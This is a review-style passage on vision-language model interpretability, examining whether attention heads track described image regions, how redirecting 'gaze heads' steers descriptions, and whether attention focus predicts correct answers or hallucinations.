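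These figures also compare early attention with the written answer, and do not measure where attention went during decoding. To test whether the drift itself matters, Du and colleagues left the video and prompt unchanged and intervened only during decoding. At every step, they raised the five heads' attention scores for frames inside the attention interval and lowered them for frames outside it. This raised mIoU from 59.4 to 60.9. Their full method, which crops the video to the interval and runs the model again when the first answer looks unreliable, reached 61.9.

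The researchers conclude that drift during decoding helps cause the errors. The experiment shows that attention in these heads influences the times the model writes, but steering attention towards a good interval might help even where attention had not drifted. Steering also gains only 1.5 points on a model that fails at least a quarter of the questions, so most failures remain. Drift probably explains some of the failures.

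### The order of layers

Within a single generation step, layer 20 computes its attention weights before the token appears but after layers 1 to 19 have run. If the internal state at layer 15 already points to "dog", attention to the dog at layer 20 may result from the choice of word rather than cause it. Checking this requires measuring, for the same word, how much attention goes to the object at each layer and how strongly the state at each layer points to the word.

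Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, developed a method for the second measurement. For each layer, they estimated how small changes in the internal state affect the final layer, averaged over many examples. They used this estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary from any intermediate state. When a picture shows a bicycle and "bicycle" ranks near the top just before the model answers, they count the concept as readable at that layer. They report that concepts are readable in intermediate states across several families of VLM, and that altering these concepts can redirect the model's answers. A word can therefore be present in the internal state and affect the answer before the last layer selects it. But the method doesn't measure attention, so it doesn't show whether attention reaches the object before the word becomes readable.

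Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, studied both layers and attention to video in one experiment. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B a video with two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. At each layer, they checked which description the model's internal states made more probable. When the detail concerned place or cause, neither description was clearly more probable in the early and middle layers, or the wrong one was. From about layer 22, the right description became increasingly more probable than the wrong one, with the shift starting slightly earlier in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-OneVision.

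The researchers then blocked attention to the video from different parts of the text. On questions about causes, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 81% of the time with the video and 62% without it. Blocking the question and both descriptions from attending to the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, most of that 19-point advantage. Blocking the response changed accuracy by only 0.25 points. In the two descriptions, nouns were consistently among the words that depended most on the video. Verbs mattered more when the descriptions differed in the order of events, but both models performed below chance on that task with this scoring method.

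This seems to conflict with Fruit-Math, where the models relied on the image at the moment they wrote the answer, but the tasks differ. In the video task, the scored response repeats one of the descriptions in the prompt, so its words can pick up visual content from tokens that have already attended to the video. In Fruit-Math, the prompt never names the fruit. A model may use the image early when the prompt supplies the words to check, and late when it has to generate the word without it being in the prompt. That would reconcile the two results, but neither study directly varied whether the prompt supplied the words.

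The layer results are harder to combine. Testa and colleagues blocked attention in all layers at once, so accuracy may drop at a layer well after the one that normally takes in information from the video. In Fruit-Math, image attention at the fruit name was above its average in early, middle and late layers, with the sharpest peaks mostly in the late ones. But *ConFoThinking* found that attention drifted away from the true object in late layers. Both can be true, because a late layer can attend strongly to the image without attending to the right part of it. In a proposed three-stage pattern, the question organises attention in the early layers, the image dominates in the middle layers and the last layers form the answer. This pattern fits the *ConFoThinking* result better than the Fruit-Math result.

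### How far ahead people look

People who describe a picture aloud usually look at each thing shortly before they name it. Psychologists call this delay the eye-voice span, which *Developmental Trends of Visual Processing of Letters and Objects* defines as the time between first fixating an item and starting to say it.

*What the Eyes Say about Speaking* (Griffin and Bock, 2000) reports an experiment that tracked speakers' eyes as they described pictures of simple events. Speakers began looking at each element less than a second before naming it. Their eye movements anticipated the order in which they mentioned the elements when the experimenters flipped the picture, changed who did what to whom, or changed the sentence structure, so their gaze was following the upcoming sentence and not just the picture's layout.

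According to *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation*, speakers divide their gaze among the people in a picture for roughly the first half second, then look at them in the order they will mention them. They look away from each one before they finish the word. *Context-based Word Acquisition for Situated Dialogue in a Virtual World* (2014) cites a finding that the eyes leave an object about 100 to 300 milliseconds after the speaker begins to say its name.

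Speakers spend part of this time finding the word. In *Viewing and naming objects*, the frequency of an object's name affected how long speakers looked at the object. The effect disappeared when they categorised the objects instead of naming them. The paper concludes that speakers move their eyes to the next object once they have retrieved the sound of the current object's name.

The eyes' lead over the voice can also disappear. In *When the Eyes No Longer Lead*, a study of reading aloud, readers looked away from a word an average of 148 milliseconds before they began to say it. But with long made-up words, they were still looking at the word 63 milliseconds after they had started to speak. Speakers may plan longer descriptions on a larger scale, and *Planning to be incremental* proposes that they plan them in clusters, alternating between planning and speaking.

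At two or three words a second, a speaker who looks at an object just under a second before naming it is about two words ahead. Image attention in Fruit-Math had no comparable lead, and there is little reason to expect one. Speakers have to look early because they need time to retrieve a name and prepare to pronounce it. A VLM can read the image and produce the name in the same decoding step, and four models did so about as accurately when they could not attend to the image during the preceding words. Attention that reaches the object only at the word itself is therefore not evidence that the model guessed.

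## Does redirecting attention change what the model says?

A model's attention can fall on the right object at the right moment without affecting the text. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the text changes. They first did this with text-only models, in a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

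Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that use one attention layer to combine the words of a text, such as a film review, into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains the prediction, words with high attention weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Neither was consistently true of their main model, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions so that each word's vector also carries information about the words around it. For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the word changed slightly. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.37 for film reviews.

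The second test replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A heatmap that highlights "waste" therefore can't show that the word was responsible for the prediction, because the model makes the same prediction when the heatmap highlights "was".

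Attention did better in a simpler model whose word vectors carried no information about neighbouring words, with an average τ of about 0.65 for film reviews. The LSTM may do worse partly because it mixes information between words. Its vector for "was" can already contain information about "waste", much as an image token can contain information about the patch next to it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but made two objections to the replacement test. First, a model learns its attention layer together with all its other parts, but Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Second, attention may be only one of several possible explanations of a prediction. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, and there are many ways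 to weight 179 numbers and get the same total.

They also trained models with equal weights on every word. On one news dataset, the F1 score hardly changed, at 0.960 compared with 0.964 for learned attention. Swapping weights on such a dataset is a weak test, since the model didn't need attention there. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706.

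They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from an "adversary", a model they had trained to match the original's predictions while using different attention. The learned weights also beat the adversary's on film reviews, but the two were level on records of patients with anaemia.

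Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights can change greatly without changing the prediction, so the weights alone do not identify what produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the original weights meaningless, and that learned weights often carry information about which words matter. They did not show that attention is a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone should explain predictions with attention rather than with saliency methods, which were designed to measure how much each input contributed to a prediction.

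These were small classifiers with a single attention layer. A VLM has hundreds or thousands of heads and writes free text, so neither conclusion necessarily applies to VLMs. The same method works on them, though, and replacing the attention of a few chosen heads can change the text completely.

### Heads that follow the description

The most direct experiment is that of Gandikota and Bau, who worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. In their six-panel comic strips, it is clear which part of the image each sentence should describe. They asked about one panel at a time and recorded each head's attention from the last token of the prompt. A head's gaze score is

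gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where Aₖⱼ is the attention that the head puts on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always puts 0.30 of its attention on the panel in question scores 0.30. A head that puts 0.30 on the first panel whatever the question scores 0.05.

Most of the model's 1,152 heads scored 0.05 or less, but a few scored above 0.5. The researchers called the top 100 gaze heads. A head that spread all its attention evenly over the six panels would score 0.17, so the score does not measure tracking alone. But the heatmaps of the highest-scoring heads show attention moving to whichever panel the question mentions.

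Most of the gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28, and a separate experiment pointed to the same layers. The researchers put a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a given panel, such as the second, with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states in the two cases, then added it to one layer at a time while the model answered the question without that instruction. This made the model count from the right when they added it in layers 20 to 28, but had no effect in other layers.

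The gaze score comes from questions that name a panel, so Gandikota and Bau also recorded attention while the model described a whole strip unprompted. The gaze heads' attention stayed on each of the six panels while the model described it, then moved to the next within a few tokens of the text doing so. When the model described the strip in reverse, their attention moved from right to left. A hundred other heads showed no such pattern. The researchers plot these results but give no summary score. The plots are fairly convincing evidence that attention tracks which panel the model is describing, but they don't show that it tracks single words or suggest that it moves before the text does.

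### Moving the attention

To redirect a head, the researchers changed its attention scores before the softmax. They added a number δ to the score of every image token in a target panel, subtracted δ from those in the other panels, and left the scores of text tokens unchanged. In most experiments δ was 10,000, and they applied the edit both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text.

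Because a head's weights add up to 1, the edit also affects its attention to text. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on text, 0.05 on the target panel and 0.15 on the other five panels. The formula gives these weights after the edit:

| | Text | Target panel | Other panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| δ = 1 | 0.807 | 0.137 | 0.056 |
| δ = 3 | 0.442 | 0.554 | 0.004 |
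| δ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

At δ = 10,000, a head that mostly attended to text puts all its attention on one panel. Gandikota and Bau tested weaker edits to check that their result did not depend on this extreme value. Redirection succeeded 79.8% of the time at δ = 10 and 33.2% at δ = 1. For a head like the one in the table, δ = 10 already moves almost all the attention to the panel, although they describe it as far softer.

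The main test used 500 new strips made with an image generator. The researchers asked the vision-language model for the main event in each strip, redirected the gaze heads to each panel in turn, and had Claude Sonnet, another AI model, pick the panel that each answer best described. Without steering, a typical answer summarised the strip, such as "A dog goes on a multi-day camping adventure." When the researchers redirected the gaze heads to the second panel, the vision-language model answered that a person was paddling a boat on a lake.

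They made the same edit to other sets of heads for comparison. The image heads are a published set chosen for unusually high attention to the image, and the localization heads come from Kang and colleagues.

| Heads redirected | Answers that match the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 image heads | 69.0% |
| 100 localization heads | 60.2% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, no gaze heads | 14.6% |
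| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Accuracy peaked at 83.1% when 100 gaze heads were redirected, compared with 16.7% for picking a panel at random. It was 36% with five heads and 73% with 200, and redirecting every head reduced the output to nonsense. The 83.1% is also the highest result from five wordings of the question, the lowest of which gave 64.7%. When the model had to describe "this panel" without being told which one, redirection succeeded 79.4% of the time.

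The researchers also switched the gaze heads to a different panel every 50 tokens as the model wrote, following a scrambled order. This time they edited attention only during writing, so the model had read the prompt normally. The model's descriptions followed the scrambled order closely, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. It still numbered its sentences "1, 2, 3" as if it were moving from left to right. Some of the text was poor, and in one example the model wrote the same two sentences about an attic twice in a row.

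The correlation depends on how the text is judged, and it fell to 0.589 when the judge saw all six segments of a description together without knowing the schedule. In this test, the judge found that 71.1% of segments described the scheduled panel, compared with 16.4% when the researchers redirected random heads. With random heads, the model described the panels in almost perfect left-to-right order (ρ = 0.983).

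Because photographs lack the clear borders of comic strips, Gandikota and Bau repeated the test on COCO images. They redirected the same heads to the box around one object and asked the model to name the main object "in this part of the image".

| Size of object | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| All | 76.5% | 25.9% |

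Steering is weaker for small objects, whose boxes cover only a few image tokens. The table understates this weakness, because the researchers left out boxes under 750 pixels in area, which removed about four-fifths of the small objects.

The judge is also less neutral in the photograph test than in the comic test. For comics, Claude saw the strip and the answer but was not told which panel was the target. For photographs, the researchers told Claude what the target object was and that they had steered the model towards it, and asked whether the answer referred to it. This could make Claude more likely to count doubtful answers as references to the target. Claude judged the random heads under the same instructions, so this leniency probably does not explain a 50-point gap, but it makes the exact percentages less reliable. Gandikota and Bau do not report checking either judge against human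 ratings.

In the comics test, a steered answer that was nearly identical to the unsteered one counted as a miss, even if it described the target panel. An edit that changed nothing would therefore score about 0%, not the 16.7% expected from guessing. Steering random heads scores 14.6%, so it does change answers, but the new answers match the target panel only about as often as guesses would.

### Models that resist steering

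Gandikota and Bau repeated the search in nine other models. They varied the number of redirected heads and report the best result for each.

| Model | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
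| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The last three models kept their vision encoders frozen during training, meaning that the encoder's parameters did not change while the rest of the model learned to describe images. In the other models, the encoder trained along with the language model. The researchers hypothesize that a frozen encoder may produce image tokens that don't specify location precisely enough for gaze heads to develop.

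The paper's best evidence that the encoder affects redirection comes from Bunny and Ovis, which use the same type of encoder. Redirection peaks at 8.3% in Bunny, where the encoder is frozen, and at 68.7% in Ovis, where it is trained. The two also have different language models, so the encoder may not be responsible for the difference.

Image processing is another possible cause. LLaVA's standard software crops an image to its central square, which would have removed five of the six panels. The researchers instead squeezed each strip into a square, which left each panel four image tokens wide in LLaVA-1.5. But steering worked in InternVL3.5, where panels were only two or three tokens wide, so narrow panels cannot be the whole explanation. Properly testing the encoder's role would require training the same VLM twice, once with the encoder frozen and once without, which Gandikota and Bau leave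 to future work.

### Do random heads steer as well?

The claim that gaze heads are special depends on which random heads they are compared with. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined this comparison in the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

They first tested how much the choice of heads depends on the search method by varying the pictures, the type of question (about a position or about a named object), and the tokens whose attention they measured. Searches on two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the pictures left a median of 84 heads in common, and changing the type of question left 55. Measuring attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt, left 49. The set of "gaze heads" therefore depends on the search, and a reasonable alternative could replace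 about half of them.

Kadir and Sonntag then tested steering without a judge. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and asked a multiple-choice question in which each answer belonged to one photograph. They redirected a set of heads to the photograph with the correct answer, then to one of the others. Their score was the probability of the correct letter in the first case minus its probability in the second. The score is 0 if the choice of photograph makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the answer. They used δ = 10,000, as Gandikota and Bau did.

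None of the 12 sets of heads found by search steered significantly better than its 20 random counterparts, which had the same number of heads in each layer. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Because they varied so widely, the result of a comparison with only one random set depends heavily on which set is drawn. Gandikota and Bau's main control was one random set.

This objection applies only partly to the gaze-head result, because Kadir and Sonntag did not repeat the comic test with many random sets. In their own grid test, heads found by Gandikota and Bau's search scored −0.003, so redirecting them had no consistent effect on the letter. In the comic test, redirecting gaze heads changed the answer 83.1% of the time. Ovis1.5 shows the same mismatch, with a rate of 68.7% in the comic test and scores near zero when Kadir and Sonntag redirected its heads on other benchmarks.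 The edit evidently affects choosing a letter and describing a panel differently, so random heads that match gaze heads when the model chooses a letter may not match them when it describes a panel.

Still, some of Gandikota and Bau's results suggest that steering depends less on gaze heads than their main comparison implies. When they drew the random heads from the lower half of the ranking instead of from layers 20 to 35, the share of redirected answers rose from 14.6% to 38.6%. In InternVL3.5-8B, steering 50 random heads redirected 40.7% of answers, compared with 36.0% for 50 gaze heads, although gaze heads did much better when 100 or more were steered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, steering 100 localization heads redirected 60.2% of answers, though only 26 of them were also in the gaze set.

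The main control was also not matched to the gaze heads by layer. Most gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28, so after excluding them, about half of the heads available in layers 20 to 35 are in layers 29 to 35, where the reverse-reading experiment had no effect. A random set from the same layers as the gaze heads would be a harder test, and might steer better than 14.6%.

The strength of the edit probably matters too. In a small pilot, Kadir and Sonntag lowered δ to 3, and the heads from Gandikota and Bau's search scored 0.308 on the grid, above all five random sets, which averaged −0.134. Heads from the same search on photographs instead of comics did not stand out (0.027 against 0.072). Two sets found from the words of a question about a named object did much better, at 0.869 and 0.789. All three successful sets steered less well at higher strengths, possibly because a very strong edit forces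 any head to carry information about the target, whatever it normally does, and cuts it off from the text it normally attends to. Five random sets are too few to settle this, but the pilot suggests that weaker edits make it easier to distinguish one set of heads from another.

Gaze heads seem unusually good at steering descriptions of comics, given gaps of over 50 points in most of the models where steering works. We won't know how unusual they are until someone runs that test against many random sets of heads from the same layers.

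### Does the model need its gaze heads?

Gandikota and Bau call the gaze heads causally sufficient to steer the output, meaning that changing them is enough to change the text while the rest of the model works as usual. Even if redirecting the heads had a perfectly specific effect, it would not show whether the model depends on them for its ordinary text. To test whether the heads are necessary, researchers can block them and check whether the model can still produce that text.

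An invented example shows how the two can differ. A picture contains a dog and a cat, and the model is about to name the dog. One gaze head puts 0.1 of its attention on the dog and adds 1 point to the score for "dog", while other heads add 4.

| | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5 | 0 | dog |
| Gaze head blocked | 4 | 0 | dog |
| Gaze head redirected to the cat | 4 | 10 | cat |

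The redirected head puts all its attention on the cat, ten times as much as it had put on the dog, so it adds 10 points to "cat" and outweighs everything else. The head can therefore control the word, but the model would have written "dog" even without that head. The edit also puts the head in a state it would not reach on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to attention weights that no trained model had produced, although those weights, unlike this edit, left the prediction unchanged.

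To test whether certain attention heads are necessary for answering correctly, Kadir and Sonntag showed Qwen3-VL-8B one photograph, asked which of four things it showed, and blocked different sets of heads from attending to the image. Without blocking, the model gave the correct letter a probability of 0.995. Blocking the 100 heads from Gandikota and Bau's search did not lower this probability, whether the search had used comics or photographs. Blocking the heads found from the words of a question about a named object lowered it to about 0.88, while blocking random sets of heads had almost no effect.

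Blocking those question-word heads only at the question and the answer options did as much damage as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last token of the prompt did none. The model had apparently passed the visual information to the question before it reached that token, along the route through the text that Kaduri and colleagues found in InternVL2-76B.

The researchers repeated the test on two-by-two grids, blocking attention to one photograph at a time. Greying out the photograph with the answer, so that no head could use it, lowered the answer's probability by 0.716 compared with hiding another photograph. Hiding it only from the heads in Gandikota and Bau's search reduced the probability by 0.004 or less. Hiding it from the sets of heads found through the question's words reduced it by between 0.19 and 0.38.

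The result does not hold for every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, blocking the heads found by Gandikota and Bau's search caused a drop of 0.223, compared with 0.060 for one random set of heads. In four other models, blocking the heads found by the search caused a drop of at most 0.024.

So steering the gaze heads does not show that the model needs them, and Qwen3-VL-8B does not need them for multiple-choice questions. It may need them for descriptions, where it has to find the words itself and may rely on the image as it writes, as in Fruit-Math. The gaze heads also include most of the heads that *How VLMs Plan What's Next* identified, using interventions, as reading the region about to be described.

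Neither Gandikota and Bau nor Kadir and Sonntag blocked the gaze heads while a model described a strip. If the descriptions stayed accurate and in order, other heads would have to be able to do the same job. If the descriptions became vague or mixed up the panels, the words would depend on the gaze heads in a way that steering alone cannot show.

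## Does attention on the right place mean a right answer?

People may trust an answer more when a heatmap highlights the right object. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Attention–Confidence Assumption, the idea that an answer is more trustworthy when attention is concentrated on the relevant region than when it is scattered. This differs from the claim that attention supports the text, because an answer can depend on attention and still be false.

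### Focused attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested the assumption in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using a set of measurements they call the VLM Reliability Probe. A month later, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the same data and headline figures, so the two papers amount to one result.

At each layer, the researchers averaged attention over all heads and all tokens of the answer, then normalised it over the image. They measured how concentrated the resulting map was in two ways. One was the spatial entropy

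H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is patch j's share of the image attention. (Kang and colleagues' entropy used clusters instead of patches.) H is 2.3 if the attention is spread evenly over ten patches and 6.4 if it is spread evenly over all 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5. For the other measure, the researchers kept only the brightest patches, using a cut-off at the top 30% of attention mass. They counted the separate groups these patches formed and subtracted one, so a map with a single focus scores 0.

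On this mix of 3,090 questions, the sharpness of attention did not predict whether the answer was right. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the group count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy.

This is weaker evidence about attention on the right place, because neither measure takes location into account. Attention on ten patches of the dog has the same entropy as attention on ten patches of the sofa. A single focus also isn't ideal for many of the questions. About two-thirds were about counting or spatial relations, where a model may need to attend to several objects. In one picture of three baseball players, attention formed three groups, which seems right for counting them but scores as less focused than one group. LLaVA answered "Four", with a probability of 92%. Another 1,000 questions came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is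 in the picture, and when the object is absent, there is no right place to attend to.

Averaging over heads may also hide a signal. When the researchers selected the heads that contributed most directly to the output and combined several attention features, the best result explained 8% of the variation in correctness in PaliGemma (a correlation of about 0.28) and under 1% in the other two models. The PaliGemma figure is the best of several attempts, so it probably overstates how strongly attention is related to correctness, but the correlation is not close to zero.

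The papers' main example of good attention with a bad answer is also questionable. PaliGemma's answer was that a dog on a surfboard was not wearing a collar, although it was wearing a red one. The attention map had an entropy of 0.321, which by the formula means at least 73% of the image attention was on a single patch. The researchers treat this as ideal attention on the dog, but it could also be an attention sink, and neither paper reports correcting for sinks. Even if the patch was on the dog, it may not have covered the collar, which the question was about.

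### Why an uninformative map can still matter

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. Attention therefore matters to the answer, even though it doesn't predict whether the answer is right. Both findings can hold because masking compares a model's answers with and without some of the image, while the correlation compares right and wrong answers that the model gave with the whole image available.

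In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions of each kind with focused attention and 100 with scattered attention.

| Right answers out of 100 | Focused attention | Scattered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one object | 90 | 70 |
| Questions about the whole scene | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

Over all 400 questions, the correlation between focus and correctness is exactly zero. If masking the most-attended patches lowered every number by ten, the model would need those patches, but the correlation would still be zero. The table also shows that pooling different kinds of questions can hide a strong relationship within each kind.

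Mann and colleagues report something similar in LLaVA-1.5. Attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct cases they examined, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. In about 15% of failures, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. The 15% is hard to interpret without knowing how often attention was this focused when the model answered correctly. If it was 40% of the time, tight focus would be a useful sign that an answer is right.

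The masking result also lacks a control, because neither paper reports what happens when a random 30% of patches is masked. Covering almost a third of any photograph might lower the score by a few points, so attention's choice of patches may not explain the whole drop.

### What a trained classifier can find in the maps

To test properties of attention other than sharpness, Mann and colleagues gave a neural network the full attention map from each of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question. They trained it to predict whether LLaVA-1.5 had answered a POPE question correctly. The network reached an AUROC of 0.725, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 72.5% of the time. Entropy and the group count scored 0.504 and 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

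The maps therefore carry information about correctness, although not in how sharp they look. The network had at most 800 training questions, which is few for so many inputs, so more data might improve it. However, the network was not given the object's location, so it may have learned to recognise the kinds of picture that LLaVA gets wrong instead of whether attention was in the right place.

Classifiers trained on the model's internal state did better, with an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. The researchers recommend these classifiers over heatmaps for judging whether to trust an answer. They also tested sampling ten answers and checking how often they agree, which requires no access to the model's internals. This method scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in the three models but took ten times the computation.

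They attribute the failure of sharpness to predict correct answers to what they call symbolic detachment. In LLaVA-1.5, attention sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then hardly changes for about 28 layers, so the map may be out of date by the time the model chooses a word. This cannot be the general explanation, because they report that PaliGemma does not show this pattern, yet sharpness is no better at predicting whether its answers are right (0.505).

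### Attention to the correct option

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, found a clear positive correlation using a measure that does depend on location. Their benchmark has eight kinds of multiple-choice puzzle based on human intelligence tests, such as paper folding and mental rotation, with the options shown in the picture. For 200 puzzles, they measured the share of image attention inside the box around the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning, using the final layer and averaging over heads.

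The correlation between this share and a right answer was 0.34. It rose to 0.41 with relative attention, the correction for sinks that Zhang and colleagues introduced.

The comparison of options within each puzzle is evidence against the possibility that attention simply follows whichever option the reasoning favours, which would produce a correlation without helping the model choose. In the 87 puzzles that the model got right, the correct option received 24% of the image attention and the wrong options averaged 16%. In the 113 that it got wrong, the chosen option received 18% and the correct one 17%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If attention simply followed the choice, the wrong options that the model chose should have stood out as well.

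Comparing within puzzles also avoids a weakness of the overall correlation. An option fills about a quarter of the picture in one kind of puzzle and an eighth in another. Even a uniform map would put more attention on larger options, and that alone could produce a correlation if puzzles with larger options were also easier.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that attention to the correct option is necessary but not sufficient for correct reasoning. A correlation cannot show that it is necessary, and performance did not drop significantly when they disabled individual heads in a Qwen model. To show that it is not sufficient, they cite an accuracy of 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option. That figure looks like an error. The model got 43.5% of all 200 puzzles right, and if the correlation is positive, accuracy should be higher than average in the top quarter.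 A quarter is also 50 puzzles, and no whole number of right answers out of 50 gives 35.7%.

### Task, measure or model?

Chance is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree. With 200 puzzles, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.46, far from the interval around 0.001. But the studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Mann and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
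|---|---|---|
| Measure | How concentrated attention is | Share of attention on the correct option |
| Questions | Mostly counting, spatial relations and yes/no | Multiple-choice puzzles |
| Attention taken from | Answer tokens, layer by layer | Reasoning tokens, final layer |
| Model | Three named models | Not named for this analysis |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.001 and −0.012 | 0.34, or 0.41 corrected |

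The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they measure attention differently. If a map puts all its attention on one patch of a wrong option, it has perfect focus by Mann and colleagues' measures but scores zero by Sinha and colleagues'.

How closely attention on the right place tracks a right answer probably also depends on the task. In a *Mind's Eye* puzzle, the right place is the correct option, so attending to option C more than the others is close to choosing C. When someone asks whether a dog is wearing a collar, the right place is the dog's neck whether the answer is yes or no. Attention to the neck can make a right answer possible, but it doesn't determine which answer the model gives. The correlation from *Mind's Eye* may therefore not hold for ordinary questions about photographs.

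The model could contribute too, but we can't check this without knowing which model Sinha and colleagues used. A direct test would measure both the sharpness and the location of attention as the same model answers the same questions. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that sharpness doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. There is also evidence that location does, but it comes from one small set of puzzles.

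### Attention as a warning of hallucination

A VLM hallucinates when its text contradicts the image or mentions something the image doesn't show. One common explanation is that the model relied too little on the image. If so, low image attention mass would be a useful warning sign.

In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) call visual attention a "faithful, training-free proxy" for the model's internal state. They read a provisional answer from each layer of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions. Object recognition was best at layer 25, where attention mass on the image was also highest. This mass was low around layer 6, in a part of the network where hallucination rates were high.

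Their decoding method, DAID, uses this pattern to adjust the score of each candidate word. At every decoding step, it finds the layer with the highest image attention mass and the earlier layer with the lowest. The new score is

(1 + β)(final + α · highest) − β · lowest

where the three terms are the word's scores at the final layer and at those two layers, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. In LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 49.6% to 35.9%.

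Two peaks at the same layer of one model are weak evidence that attention is faithful. The pattern is also about layers rather than individual answers, so layer 25 may recognise objects best on average and still be wrong on the questions the model gets wrong.

*When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said that a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model's attention mass on the image stayed high as the wrong answer formed, and peaked at the layer that produced it. When the model hallucinated answers on part of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, the layer with the highest mass favoured the right answer only 7.7% of the time.

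They proposed measuring the structure of attention instead of its amount. For each patch, they add up the attention on its four neighbours and subtract four times the patch's own attention. The Laplacian energy of a map is the square root of the sum of these squared differences, averaged over heads. Suppose a head puts 0.25 of its attention on each of four patches. If the patches form a square block, the energy is 1.22. If they are scattered, it is 2.24. Both maps have an image attention mass of 1 and an entropy of 1.39, so only the energy differs between them.

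In the hallucinated answers, the layer with the lowest energy favoured the right answer 43% of the time. That is too weak to support Cao and colleagues' claim that this recovers the ground truth, because on yes/no questions that the model got wrong, a layer that picked an answer at random would be right about half the time. The 43% may only mean that the layer didn't clearly favour either answer. Low energy can also occur without coherent attention on an object. A uniform attention map has almost no energy. A head that puts hardly any attention on the image also has almost none, because the researchers compute energy from raw weights.

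Their decoding method, LaSCD, provides better evidence. Its basic form subtracts a small multiple of the word scores at the layer with the highest energy, because the wrong answer often takes hold there. They also tried other ways of choosing the layer. The table gives the average of two error rates for LLaVA-1.5's captions: the share of captions with an invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented.

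| How the method chose its layer | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 32.7% |
| Image attention mass | 30.4% |
| Always layer 20 | 29.0% |
| Entropy | 28.8% |
| Laplacian energy | 26.2% |

Choosing a layer by attention mass worked worse than using the same layer every time, while choosing by energy worked better. This supports the claim that the structure of attention contains information that its amount does not.

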